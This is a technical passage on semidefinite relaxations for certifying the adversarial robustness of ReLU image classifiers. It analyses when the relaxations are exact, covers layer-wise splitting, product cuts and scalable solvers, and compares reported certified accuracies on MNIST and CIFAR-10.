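Zhang's assumptions are fairly restrictive, though he describes them as mild. κ is never below 1, so the radius must be less than a quarter of the smallest target output, ẑ_min, which must be positive. If the target comes from a real image, some neurons will usually be off and ẑ_min will be zero. In addition, the inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. For the single neuron above, the conditions guarantee exactness up to a radius of 0.25, while the true limit is 0.5.

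### Why a second layer breaks exactness

Zhang's example for depth is f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)). The second ReLU doesn't affect the output, so the true answer is the same as before, but the relaxation changes because q now feeds another neuron and no longer has to lie in a ball around the target. By the argument above, q only has to satisfy the hyperbolic inequality, with q in place of p.

To see what that costs, fix q and find the cheapest p. The condition q·q ≤ p·q puts p on or beyond the plane that passes through the tip of q at right angles to it. For a negative start, the distance from x̂e to that plane is

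‖q‖ − x̂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between q and e. With x̂ = −1 this is ‖q‖ + cos θ. Tilting q away from e reduces the cosine, so the relaxation gains from a tilt unless q has to get longer by at least as much. In the ball, q lengthens quickly as it tilts. The hyperbola curves around the origin, so q can tilt a long way and hardly lengthen. At ρ = 0.4 and for small tilts, it lengthens 3.5 times more slowly than in the ball.

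On the edge of the hyperbolic region, cos θ = (1 − ρ²)/‖q‖ − ρ. At ρ = 0.4, the distance is therefore ‖q‖ + 0.84/‖q‖ − 0.4. Its minimum is about 1.43, at ‖q‖ = √0.84, compared with exactly 1.6 for one layer at the same radius. The next table shows the results for other radii, with the start at −1 and the target at 1.

| Radius ρ | True distance | SDP, one layer | SDP, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
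| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

For this start, the two-layer relaxation is loose at every radius between 0 and 1. Zhang proves exactness for several layers only in the trivial case where the start already meets the target, so the distance is zero.

His relaxation leaves out the limits on hidden neurons that the 2018 certifier derives from pre-activation bounds. These limits restrict how far q can tilt, so a certifier with tight bounds may lose less tightness as layers are added than the table suggests.

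### Zhang's experiments

Zhang tested the prediction on MNIST with two networks. One has three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and takes images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The other takes full-size images and has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. He truncated each network after one, two or three layers and solved 1,000 instances of the target problem per setting, over a range of radii. Each instance started from a new image and used the previous image's output as its target, so some input could always reach the target exactly. He counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

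On the convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in 100% of one-layer instances and 0% of instances with two or more layers. The fully connected network followed the same general pattern. Its one-layer failures were most common at intermediate radii, as the theorem predicts. An interior-point solver took 5 to 20 minutes per instance on the fully connected network. The convolutional network was too large for this solver, so Zhang used a low-rank factorization, which took 15 to 60 minutes.

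The low-rank method can get stuck and miss a rank-one solution that exists, so the 0% could include some solver failures. In Zhang's experience, the method succeeded whenever the relaxation was tight, though he says this is not guaranteed. The 100% is more reliable, because a rank-one solution that meets the method's optimality conditions is provably the global optimum. One-layer exactness in the target problem also extends well beyond the conditions under which Zhang could prove it. The first convolutional layer has more than 2,500 neurons for 784 pixels, and the first fully connected layer has 50 neurons for 49 pixels, so WWᵀ has no inverse in either case.

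### Back to the margin problem

The SDP can still be loose for ordinary certification of a one-layer network. In the two-neuron example, which has a single hidden layer, the SDP's bound is 2.41a, while the true value is 2a. The same layer has κ = 1, so the theorem does guarantee exactness for the target problem at small radii.

The two problems become equivalent only in a limit. The outputs with a zero or negative margin fill a half-space, which is a ball of infinite radius. Zhang places a ball inside the half-space, touching its boundary, and lets its radius ρ grow. The centre moves away only about as fast as the radius grows, so the radius cannot stay below a quarter of the smallest target output, and the one-layer conditions fail well before the limit. At a finite radius the ball also leaves out some successful attacks, so the distance to the ball can be longer than the distance to the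 nearest adversarial example and does not certify robustness.

If the relaxation of the smallest-attack problem is exact, the target relaxation must be exact in the limit of very large radii. A target relaxation that stays loose in that limit therefore proves that the smallest-attack relaxation is loose, but one that becomes exact does not prove that the smallest-attack relaxation is exact. Zhang infers from the multi-layer results that the smallest-attack relaxation is generally loose too. This is plausible, but strictly it requires the target relaxation to be loose at very large radii, and the multi-layer experiments do not isolate that case.

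He also tried balls of increasing radius on a network with one layer of 50 neurons. In the example he plots, the relaxation was exact for radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and from 60 upwards, and loose between 0.4 and 60. No solution existed below 0.07. In the loose range, the solver returned an input that missed the ball but changed the classification, so a loose relaxation could still produce a working attack.

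### DeepSDP and the 2025 conditions

Certification normally fixes the region of inputs and bounds the output. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, do this from the dual side, with a method now known as DeepSDP. Let v be the vector that holds 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs. The method writes each known fact about the network as a quadratic inequality vᵀQₖv ≥ 0. For a box these are (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0, for a ball there is the single inequality ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² ≥ 0, and each ReLU supplies its three conditions. The safety claim has the form vᵀSv ≤ 0. It might state, for example, that the rival's lead over the correct class is at most d. DeepSDP then searches for multipliers λₖ ≥ 0 (of either sign for equations) such that

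S + Σ λₖQₖ has no positive eigenvalue.

If the solver finds multipliers λₖ that make S + Σ λₖQₖ negative semidefinite, the network is safe. For any real input, vᵀ(S + Σ λₖQₖ)v is then at most zero and each λₖvᵀQₖv is at least zero, so vᵀSv ≤ 0. Control theorists call this argument the S-procedure. Minimizing d gives the bound on the rival's lead, and with the same constraints this problem is the dual of the lifted-matrix SDP. Fazlyab and colleagues also add constraints that link pairs of neurons, which are valid because all the neurons apply the same function. They say their bounds are tighter than the 2018 relaxation's, especially on deep networks.

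Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) give three single-layer cases in which they find DeepSDP exact. The first is one neuron, ReLU(x + b), with a region centred on x̂ ≥ −b, so the unperturbed input puts the neuron at or above its threshold. In the vector picture with b = 0, the output is at most (p·e + ‖p‖)/2. Both terms are largest at the top end of the region, on the axis, if the centre is positive, but p can gain length by tilting if the centre is negative. For example, the neuron with range −4 to 0 from the 2018 relaxation has its centre at −2, and the SDP allows an output of 0.5 when the correct output is 0. Zhang's theorem has a similar threshold, since his relaxation is exact at every radius when the starting point is at or above zero.

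The second case is a box with a diagonal weight matrix, where each neuron has its own input and the problem splits into separate one-neuron problems. The proof again requires each neuron's pre-activation to be nonnegative at the centre. The SDP has no advantage over the linear relaxation in either case. The triangle is the convex hull of a single ReLU, so the linear relaxation is exact for separate neurons and a linear objective, wherever the centre lies.

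The third case, a Euclidean ball of inputs, would matter much more. Azuma and colleagues claim that DeepSDP is always exact for a single layer in this case, without Zhang's limits on the radius or the weights. The two-neuron example is consistent with this claim. If a ball of radius a replaces the box, the constraint limits the sum of the two input vectors' squared lengths, and the SDP's bound falls from 2.41a to the true maximum of 2a.

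But a slightly larger example seems to contradict exactness for one layer. Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and six neurons without biases whose weights are these vectors and their negatives. The inputs fill the unit disc, and the objective is the sum of the six outputs, which never exceeds 2 for real inputs. The relaxation can make the two input vectors perpendicular to each other and to e, each with length 1/√2. Each neuron's input then has value 0 but is represented by a vector of length 1/√2, so the neuron can output half that length, for a total of 6/(2√2), or about 2.12. The constraints on pairs of neurons do not exclude this solution either.

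In the 2018 tests, the inputs ranged over a box and the weights mixed them. Neither Zhang nor Azuma and colleagues prove that the relaxation is exact in this setting, and the two-neuron example rules out a general proof.

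## Splitting the matrix by layers and adding linear cuts

The 2018 relaxation can be loose even for a single layer when the inputs range over a box, and more layers make it looser. It can be tightened by adding cuts, which are inequalities that hold for every real input but rule out some of the relaxation's impossible solutions. But each cut adds work for a solver that may already need hours per image, so in 2021 Batten and colleagues made the matrix smaller as well as adding the triangle inequality. In 2022, Lan and colleagues added cuts made from products of inequalities.

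### One matrix per pair of layers

The 2018 constraints involve only products of values within a layer or between neighbouring layers. The entry for the product of a first-layer neuron and a third-layer neuron is therefore constrained only by the condition that the whole matrix be positive semidefinite. Batten and colleagues replace the large matrix with a chain of small ones, each covering the number 1 and two neighbouring layers. Every hidden layer except the last belongs to two small matrices, which must agree on all the entries they share, namely the neurons' values and the products of every pair of neurons in that layer.

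The vector picture shows why splitting the matrix loses no tightness. Each small matrix supplies a vector for e and one for every neuron in its two layers. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection. So if two neighbouring matrices agree on their shared layer, we can rotate or reflect the second set to make its vectors for that layer match those in the first. Repeating this for each pair of neighbours gives one set of vectors for the entire network, and their dot products fill in the missing entries of a large positive semidefinite matrix. The margin stays the same because it depends only on the last layer.

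This is a case of chordal decomposition, which *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) reviews in general. Each row of the matrix is represented by a point, and two points are joined if the problem uses the entry that links them. The split loses nothing if every loop of four or more points has a link between two points that are not neighbours on the loop. In one of the paper's examples, a 3 × 3 matrix has 2, 0.5 and 2 on the diagonal, 1 in the entries next to the diagonal, and an unknown corner value. Both 2 × 2 blocks are positive semidefinite, so some corner value must make the whole matrix positive semidefinite; 2 does, but 0 does not.

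Valid blocks may not combine into a valid matrix if the connections between variables form a loop without a shortcut. Suppose four quantities form a ring in which three neighbouring pairs have correlation 1 and the fourth pair has correlation −1. Each pair is possible by itself, but the three perfect correlations force the fourth to be 1 as well. The layers of a plain feed-forward network form a chain, which contains no such ring. A connection that skips several layers would create one, and so could a cut that multiplies neurons from distant layers. The blocks would then have to cover more layers.

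The benchmark network 9×100 has 784 input pixels and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons (the 9 also counts the output layer). Splitting its single matrix of 1 + 784 + 800 = 1,585 rows gives one matrix with 885 rows and seven with 201. Part of an interior-point solver's work scales with the sum of the cubes of these sizes, which the split reduces by a factor of about five. Most of the remaining sum comes from the pixels, which the split cannot separate.

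The agreement conditions offset some of the saving. Each shared layer has 100 values and 5,050 distinct products, so the seven shared layers need 36,050 equations. According to Zheng and colleagues, most general-purpose solvers on a regular computer can handle at most a few thousand. Batten and colleagues therefore used a routine that merges neighbouring blocks where this helps. They also tried FastSDP, a version that needs less computation because neighbouring matrices agree only on the neurons' values, not the products. The rotation argument then fails, and the bound can get worse.

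### The triangle inside the SDP

The 2018 relaxation can be looser than the triangle for a single ReLU, so Batten and colleagues add the triangle's upper edge as a constraint on the matrix entries. For a neuron with incoming value x between l and u, it is

P[z] ≤ k(P[x] − l) + max(l, 0), where k = (max(u, 0) − max(l, 0))/(u − l).

For the neuron with l = −4 and u = 1, the largest output allowed at x = 0 falls from 1 to 0.8. For an always-off neuron, k is 0 and the output must be 0, so the neuron's row and column can be deleted. For an always-on neuron, k is 1 and the output's value must equal the input's. Any solution of the combined relaxation also satisfies both older relaxations, so the combined relaxation's bound is at least as good as the better of their two bounds.

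*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* later compared the 2018 SDP with LayerSDP, the full version of Batten and colleagues' certifier, on the same 100 images. LayerSDP raised certified accuracy from 52% to 75% on a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons (6×100), from 22% to 35% on 9×100, and from 76% to 92% on 6×200. Splitting the matrix leaves the optimum unchanged, so these gains should come from the linear cuts of the triangle relaxation.

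The next table gives Batten and colleagues' own results on the first 100 MNIST test images. Cells with two numbers show certified accuracy in per cent, then solver time per image in seconds. The times for the 2018 SDP are averages over three images.

| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Linear relaxation | FastSDP | LayerSDP | Time, 2018 SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 94 | 65 | 72 / 81 | 91 / 160 | 3,974 |
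| Trained against a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 80 | 79 | same as LayerSDP | 80 / 12 | 2,453 |
| Trained with a gradient penalty | 0.1 | 84 | 35 | same as LayerSDP | 84 / 3,392 | 17,726 |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91 | 21 | 24 / 31 | 75 / 545 | 2,456 |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86 | 18 | 18 / 39 | 35 / 470 | 2,386 |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96 | 30 | 33 / 89 | 92 / 2,133 | 16,030 |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 91 | 27 | 27 / 131 | 42 / 1,874 | 19,698 |

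On the four deepest networks, FastSDP certifies at most three points more than the linear relaxation. Almost all of LayerSDP's advantage on these networks depends on passing the pairwise products from one layer to the next.

The matrix can't be split by layers for the two networks with one hidden layer, yet the time for one of them fell from 2,453 seconds to 12. That speedup must come from deleting always-off neurons, since most of this network's neurons are stable, and from setting up the problem more efficiently.

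On the two deepest networks, LayerSDP still fails to certify about half the images that survive the attack. Two linear certifiers that go beyond the single-neuron triangle relaxation had already certified 37% and 38% of images on 9×100, and 51% and 53% on 9×200. LayerSDP certifies far more images than they do on 6×100, where they reached 43% to 44%.

### Multiplying inequalities

In the two-neuron example, adding the triangle constraint does not change the SDP's optimum. At that optimum, each neuron receives a and outputs 1.21a, which is within the triangle's upper limit of 1.5a. Excluding this solution requires a cut that involves both neurons.

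The reformulation-linearization technique (RLT) is a standard way to make such cuts. If two expressions are non-negative for every real input, so is their product. RLT expands this product and replaces each product of values with the matching matrix entry, which gives a linear inequality on the matrix. The constraint on x² in the 2018 relaxation is already of this kind, since it comes from (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0.

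Lan and colleagues apply the technique to a neuron's output z and a value x in the layer before it, each with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They use three products:

(z − l_z)(x − l_x) ≥ 0, (z − l_z)(u_x − x) ≥ 0, (u_z − z)(x − l_x) ≥ 0.

The first of these, for example, becomes

P[xz] ≥ l_x P[z] + l_z P[x] − l_x l_z.

Cuts like this restrict matrix entries that the older relaxation constrains only loosely. That relaxation's ReLU equation fixes only the weighted sum of a neuron's products with the previous layer, so errors in individual products can cancel out.

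### A product with the wrong sign

A different product exposes the impossible solution in the two-neuron example. Let s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the values that enter the two neurons. A ReLU never returns less than it receives, so for a real network

(z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂) ≥ 0.

At the SDP's optimum, the vector for x₁ is ae and the vector for x₂ is af, where f is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The incoming vectors are therefore a(e + f) and a(e − f), each of length √2·a. In the vector picture of Raghunathan and colleagues, the output vector that reaches furthest along e is half the incoming vector plus half its length times e:

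q₁ = (a/2)(e + f) + (√2·a/2)e, q₂ = (a/2)(e − f) + (√2·a/2)e.

Subtracting the incoming vectors leaves

q₁ − a(e + f) = (a/2)[(√2 − 1)e − f],

q₂ − a(e − f) = (a/2)[(√2 − 1)e + f].

The dot product of these two differences is the value that the matrix gives to (z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂):

(a²/4)[(√2 − 1)² − 1] = −(√2 − 1)a²/2 ≈ −0.21a².

No real network can produce a negative value here, so the cut excludes the solution.

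The cut also improves the bound, though it does not make it exact. Let D be the sum of the two difference vectors, E the first minus the second, and r the length of D. The total output is then (2p₁ + D)·e, where p₁ and p₂ are the vectors for x₁ and x₂. Adding the two ReLU equations gives

‖D‖² + ‖E‖² + 2D·p₁ + 2E·p₂ = 0,

and the cut requires E to be no longer than D. Since p₁ and p₂ have length at most a, the squared length of 2p₁ + D is at most 4a² + 4ar − 3r² for r up to a, and below 5a² beyond that. The first expression peaks at 16a²/3 when r = 2a/3, so the bound falls from 2.41a to 4a/√3, or about 2.31a. With a = 0.1, as before, the certified margin rises from 0.0086 to 0.019, while the real one is 0.05.

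Lan and colleagues considered this product in 2022 but left it out, saying that positive semidefiniteness already implies it. That is true when a neuron's difference is multiplied by itself, because the result is a squared length, but not when the differences come from two different neurons, as the −0.21a² shows.

None of the cuts they did add excludes the solution. For example, the matrix entry for z₁x₂ is 0.5a², and their cuts allow anything from −1.21a² to 0.79a².

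### Ranking the cuts

Two hidden layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs of neurons between them and therefore 30,000 cuts of the three kinds above. Adding them all would be very slow. Lan and colleagues rank the cuts for each neuron by the absolute value of the weight on x, because an input with a large weight has more influence on the neuron. They illustrate this with ReLU(0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1), where both inputs range from 0 to 1. The cuts on x₂ alone shrink the feasible region almost as much as the full set of cuts.

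The certifier solves the SDP with the top fraction of the cuts in each neuron's list, and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it increases the fraction and solves again. The bound cannot get worse, because each round keeps the earlier cuts. The order of the cuts depends only on the network's weights, so the certifier does not check which cuts the current solution violates.

Lan and colleagues chose the fractions after tests on small random networks with two inputs and two outputs. One group had 4, 6, 8 or 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons, and another had three layers of 10 to 100 neurons each. They added the cuts in steps of 10% and measured the region of outputs that the relaxation allowed. LayerSDP was looser on deeper networks, and the cuts helped more there. The first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement, and later cuts mainly added time.

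They also derived cuts that multiply a triangle edge by the output of another neuron in the same layer. These can tighten the relaxation, but the tested version omits them because the weights can't be used to tell which pairs matter. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) points out that computation also limits the number of cuts because the certifier has to solve a separate SDP for every rival class.

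### Results with the product cuts

On MNIST, Lan and colleagues' certifier, RLT-SDP, used the top 10% of the cuts and then, if necessary, the top 20%. In the next table, "interval" means pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, and "symbolic" means the tighter bounds that Batten and colleagues used. Cells with two numbers show certified accuracy in per cent and solver time per image in seconds, estimated from five images.

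| Network | Accuracy under PGD | LayerSDP, interval | RLT-SDP, interval | LayerSDP, symbolic | RLT-SDP, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 94 | 80 / 2,164 | 88 / 3,622 | 91 | 94 |
| Trained against a linear relaxation | 80 | 80 / 145 | 80 / 159 | 80 | 80 |
| Trained with a gradient penalty | 84 | 80 / 4,373 | 84 / 11,141 | 84 | 84 |
| 6×100 | 91 | 60 / 1,900 | 82 / 3,297 | 75 | 90 |
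| 9×100 | 86 | 22 / 7,119 | 56 / 10,800 | 35 | 70 |

The table separates two sources of looseness, the pre-activation bounds and the lack of linear cuts. On the PGD-trained network, better bounds raise LayerSDP's certified accuracy by 11 points and the cuts add 8. On the much deeper 9×100 network, better bounds add 13 points and the cuts add 34. Together they add 48 points on that network, but its certified accuracy is still 16 points below its accuracy under attack.

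For the last row, 9×100, Lan and colleagues give ε = 0.015 and say that earlier papers used the same value, but Batten and colleagues used 0.026. The discrepancy is probably a slip. If it is not, the symbolic LayerSDP and PGD figures, both from the 2021 paper, do not belong in the same row as the others.

LayerSDP also took 7,119 seconds on the 9×100 network here, compared with 470 in 2021. Lan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to leaving out the routine that merges blocks. Looser pre-activation bounds, which leave fewer neurons to delete, may also have contributed.

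The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000 nodes. The 82% was measured at ε = 0.1 on a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, whose training favoured bound propagation. The 0% comes from older certifiers, since the paper gives no LayerSDP accuracy for this network. In the 2023 tests, LayerSDP certified 83% with different pre-activation bounds, so the product cuts did not cause the improvement.

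### The iterative relaxation of 2023

In 2023 Lan and colleagues built on LayerSDP to address the missing rank condition directly. If one of the small matrices has rank one, every weighted combination of its vectors lies along e. Their new relaxation, IterSDP, requires this for one chosen set of weights per matrix.

The weights come from the always-on neurons. The triangle makes such a neuron's output equal to its input in value, but the two vectors can still differ in directions perpendicular to e. The combination sums input minus output over the layer's always-on neurons, and the new condition forces these perpendicular differences to sum to zero. In the last matrix, the combination also includes the margin.

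For every matrix but the last, the value of the combination is a known constant, so the condition is linear in the matrix entries. In the last matrix the value is the unknown margin m (apart from a constant), and the condition P[m²] = P[m]² is not convex. The algorithm therefore works with a trial value t, which starts at LayerSDP's bound. It minimizes

J = P[m²] − 2tP[m] + t²

subject to P[m] ≥ t, with a heavy penalty for violating the conditions on the other matrices. A solution that meets all the conditions has no penalty and J = (P[m] − t)². If the minimum of the whole objective is J*, the margin of any such solution must be at least t + √J*, which becomes the next t. The certifier repeats this until the margin is positive or the minimum reaches zero.

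The guarantee assumes that the solver finds the minimum exactly, and the square root magnifies any error. If the solver returned 10⁻⁶ when the true minimum is zero, t would rise by 10⁻³ without justification.

The new condition also leaves the bound at 2.41a in the two-neuron example, because neither neuron is always on and the two output vectors sum to (1 + √2)ae, which already lies along e.

Lan and colleagues tested IterSDP on the first 100 images of each dataset. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs. Cells with two numbers again show certified accuracy in per cent and seconds per image.

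| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | LayerSDP | IterSDP | Beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 94 | 91 / 1,866 | 92 / 2,471 | 88 / 8 |
| Trained against a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 80 | 80 / 145 | 80 / 203 | 80 / 0.1 |
| Trained with a gradient penalty | 0.1 | 84 | 84 / 6,643 | 84 / 10,612 | 76 / 65 |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91 | 75 / 1,414 | 83 / 3,749 | 78 / 238 |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86 | 35 / 446 | 47 / 625 | 69 / 461 |
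| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96 | 92 / 3,180 | 94 / 5,597 | 84 / 190 |
| 8×1024, trained at 0.1 | 0.1 | 89 | 83 / 1,883 | 86 / 2,509 | not reported |
| 8×1024, trained at 0.3 | 0.3 | 34 | 28 / 404 | 33 / 817 | not reported |
| 3×20, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 20 | 17 / 3,663 | 18 / 4,264 | 17 / 0.2 |

IterSDP certifies up to 12 percentage points more images than LayerSDP. It usually takes less than twice as long, since it runs only on images that LayerSDP failed to certify. The paper says that IterSDP always gives a tighter solution than RLT-SDP, the 2022 method, because the product cuts from RLT-SDP could be added to it. But the experiments do not test that combination, and the table does not include results for RLT-SDP. In the two papers' results, RLT-SDP certified more images than IterSDP on 6×100 (90% against 83%) and, if ε was the same, on 9×100 (70% against 47%).

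In 2022, RLT-SDP certified 26% on the last of the MNIST networks. The certificate looked perfectly tight because Lan and colleagues quoted the same figure from another paper for accuracy under PGD. The 2023 figure for accuracy under PGD on the first 100 images is 34%, which leaves a gap of eight points.

The 2023 paper's linear baseline is no more reliable. It certifies 7% of the images on the PGD-trained network, while Batten and colleagues' linear relaxation certified 65% of the same images at the same ε. The gap is probably due to looser pre-activation bounds in the 2023 paper.

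On the 9×100 network, Beta-CROWN's branch-and-bound certified 22 percentage points more images than IterSDP in less time. RLT-SDP certified 70%, about the same as Beta-CROWN, but needed roughly three hours per image. Later work combines layered SDPs with branch-and-bound.

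## Solvers for large and deep networks

Lan and colleagues' product cuts reduce the relaxation gap, but they make an already slow certifier slower. Solvers that need less computation can handle larger networks, but they may stop before reaching the relaxation's optimum, which adds solver error to the bound. Extra cuts reduce only the relaxation gap and a better solver reduces only the solver error, so which improvement helps more depends on which of the two is larger.

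### Why stopping early is safe

Dathathri and colleagues solve the dual problem, where stopping early still leaves a valid proof. The two-neuron example shows why. Let s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the incoming values, with both inputs between −a and a. A real ReLU satisfies z(s − z) = 0, so for any positive number λ, a real network has

z₁ + z₂ = z₁ + λz₁(s₁ − z₁) + z₂ + λz₂(s₂ − z₂).

Now let z₁ and z₂ be any numbers at all. The terms in z₁ cannot exceed (1 + λs₁)²/(4λ), and the same holds for z₂ and s₂. Adding the two limits gives

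z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/(2λ) + x₁ + λ(x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ a + 1/(2λ) + λa².

Every positive value of the multiplier λ gives a valid bound. In the earlier example, a = 0.1 and the correct class scores 0.25. With λ = 4 the bound on the rival's score is 0.265, which is too high to certify the input, but any λ between 5 and 10 certifies it. For instance, λ = 6 gives 0.243. The best λ, about 7.07, gives the SDP's optimum of 0.241. The true maximum is 0.2, so the bound at λ = 4 is 0.065 too high, of which 0.041 is the relaxation gap and 0.024 is solver error.

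A full-size network has several multipliers per neuron, one for each constraint. The certifier then has to maximize a quadratic function of thousands of variables, which is hard in general, so Dathathri and colleagues bound it with an eigenvalue. They use the precomputed bounds to rescale every neuron's value to between −1 and 1, and put the number 1 and all N values into a vector v. For given multipliers, the function has the form c + ½vᵀMv, where c is a constant and M a symmetric matrix. Choose any non-negative numbers κᵢ, one for each entry of v, and let diag(κ) be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M, or zero if that eigenvalue is positive. Since no entry of v is larger than 1 in size,

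vᵀMv = Σκᵢvᵢ² − vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v ≤ Σκᵢ − m(N + 1).

The certified bound is c plus half of the right-hand side, and it holds for all non-negative multipliers and all non-negative κ. The factor N + 1 makes large networks harder to bound tightly because it multiplies small errors. With 10,000 neurons, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 loosens the bound by about 0.5.

### Finding the eigenvalue without storing the matrix

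The solver starts from simple multipliers and improves them in small steps, up to 15,000 for a fully connected network and 150,000 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At each step it finds the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, holds it fixed, and differentiates the bound to see how the multipliers should change. If a multiplier becomes negative, the solver sets it to zero.

The Lanczos algorithm finds the eigenvector using only products of the matrix with trial vectors. Each product takes roughly as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network, the basic operation of training. Ordinary training software can therefore compute these products on a graphics processor without storing the matrix. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than to its fourth power.

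Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so a bound based on it is slightly too optimistic and could certify an unsafe input. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final bound with a full eigendecomposition, which takes about 5 minutes on a convolutional network, compared with about 0.1 seconds for Lanczos. On one CIFAR-10 network the two bounds differed by 0.14 on average, which is not negligible given that the average gap between the certified bound and the PGD result was 0.60.

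The final check still depends on correct code. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) presents a first-order SDP solver that has machine-checked proofs for its linear algebra routines. The proofs do not cover convergence, but a certifier's bound can be valid even if the solver has not converged.

### What the first-order method certified

The table gives results, in per cent, on 500 test images per network. The smaller convolutional network has about 10,000 neurons and the larger one about 20,000. The linear baseline is the triangle relaxation.

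| Network and training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | First-order SDP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller convolutional, on PGD examples | 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, on PGD examples | 0.1 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional, on ordinary and PGD examples | 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, on PGD examples | 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
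| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, on stronger PGD examples | 2/255 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

The paper's headline figures, a rise from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10, come from the two smaller convolutional networks. Both comparisons probably overstate the SDP's advantage, because the same team's linear relaxation did much worse than Batten and colleagues' version on the PGD-trained network of 2018. The appendix also reports the same CIFAR-10 figures, 39.6% and 5.8%, for a network trained only on PGD examples, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

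The paper also reports that a mixed-integer solver certified 34.4% of images on the network with two layers of 100. This looks like a misreading, since 34.4% is the share of images that Salman and colleagues' exact solver failed to prove safe. That solver certified about 65.6%, which is still well below the SDP's 79.2%.

To measure solver error, Dathathri and colleagues ran the first-order method and MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver that is almost exact on problems of this size, on ten images with the PGD-trained network of 2018. MOSEK's bound was on average 0.80 above the PGD result, a difference that includes the relaxation gap and any weakness of the attack. The first-order bound was 0.10 higher than MOSEK's. On the same network, replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN bounds raised certified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%. Solver error was therefore a minor problem on this network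 compared with loose pre-activation bounds.

MOSEK cannot run on the convolutional networks, so nobody can separate the relaxation's error from the solver's there in the same way. The gap between the SDP and PGD results grows from 13 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network to 31 on the larger one trained on ordinary-strength PGD examples. Dathathri and colleagues saw it grow further on still larger networks, and they leave open whether the relaxation or the solver causes this. The method is also slow, taking up to 15 minutes for each fully connected problem and 3 hours for each convolutional one.

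The last test was on an image decoder, the half of a variational autoencoder that turns a short numerical code back into a picture. The goal was to prove that the picture stays within a squared distance of 40.97 from the original digit when every number in the code moves by up to α standard deviations. That threshold is the median squared distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label. The squared-distance objective is quadratic, so it fits an SDP directly, while a linear method has to relax it first.

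On 100 digits, the SDP certified almost every case that PGD could not break, up to about α = 0.1. It still certified half the digits at α = 0.5, while interval arithmetic fell to half at about α = 0.01. Because interval arithmetic is the weakest standard method, the match with PGD is better evidence of the SDP's tightness than this fiftyfold difference.

### Replacing the matrix with a thin factor

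Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, keep the lifted matrix but store it in compressed form using the Burer–Monteiro factorization, P = UUᵀ. U has one row for the number 1 and one for each input and neuron, but only r columns. Any matrix of the form UUᵀ is positive semidefinite.

In the vector picture, the rows of U are the vectors e, p and q, confined to r dimensions. When r = 1, they all lie on one line and we have the exact problem. When U has as many columns as rows, we have the 2018 SDP. The best solution of the two-neuron example uses only the directions e and f, so r = 2 is enough for it. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, the full matrix has about 485,000 distinct entries, while U with ten columns has fewer than 10,000.

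The problem in U is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the margin but a larger one would. The margin there is too high to serve as a certificate. Chiu and Zhang therefore take their certified bound from the dual problem, which is the same convex problem for every r. They describe the low-rank relaxation as at least as tight as the 2018 SDP. This is true of its optimum, but the bound they can prove never exceeds the optimum of the full SDP with the same constraints.

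The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run PGD to find a promising attack, use its neuron values as the first column of U, and fill the remaining columns with small random numbers. The search starts with r = 2.
2. Run a general non-linear solver until it reaches a point that meets the usual first-order conditions for a minimum. The solver also returns multipliers.
3. Combine the objective and the constraints, weighted by the multipliers, into a matrix S, and compute its smallest eigenvalue. If it is not negative, up to a small tolerance, stop.
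4. Otherwise add a column to U, shift the rows slightly in the new direction by amounts taken from the eigenvector, and go back to step 2.

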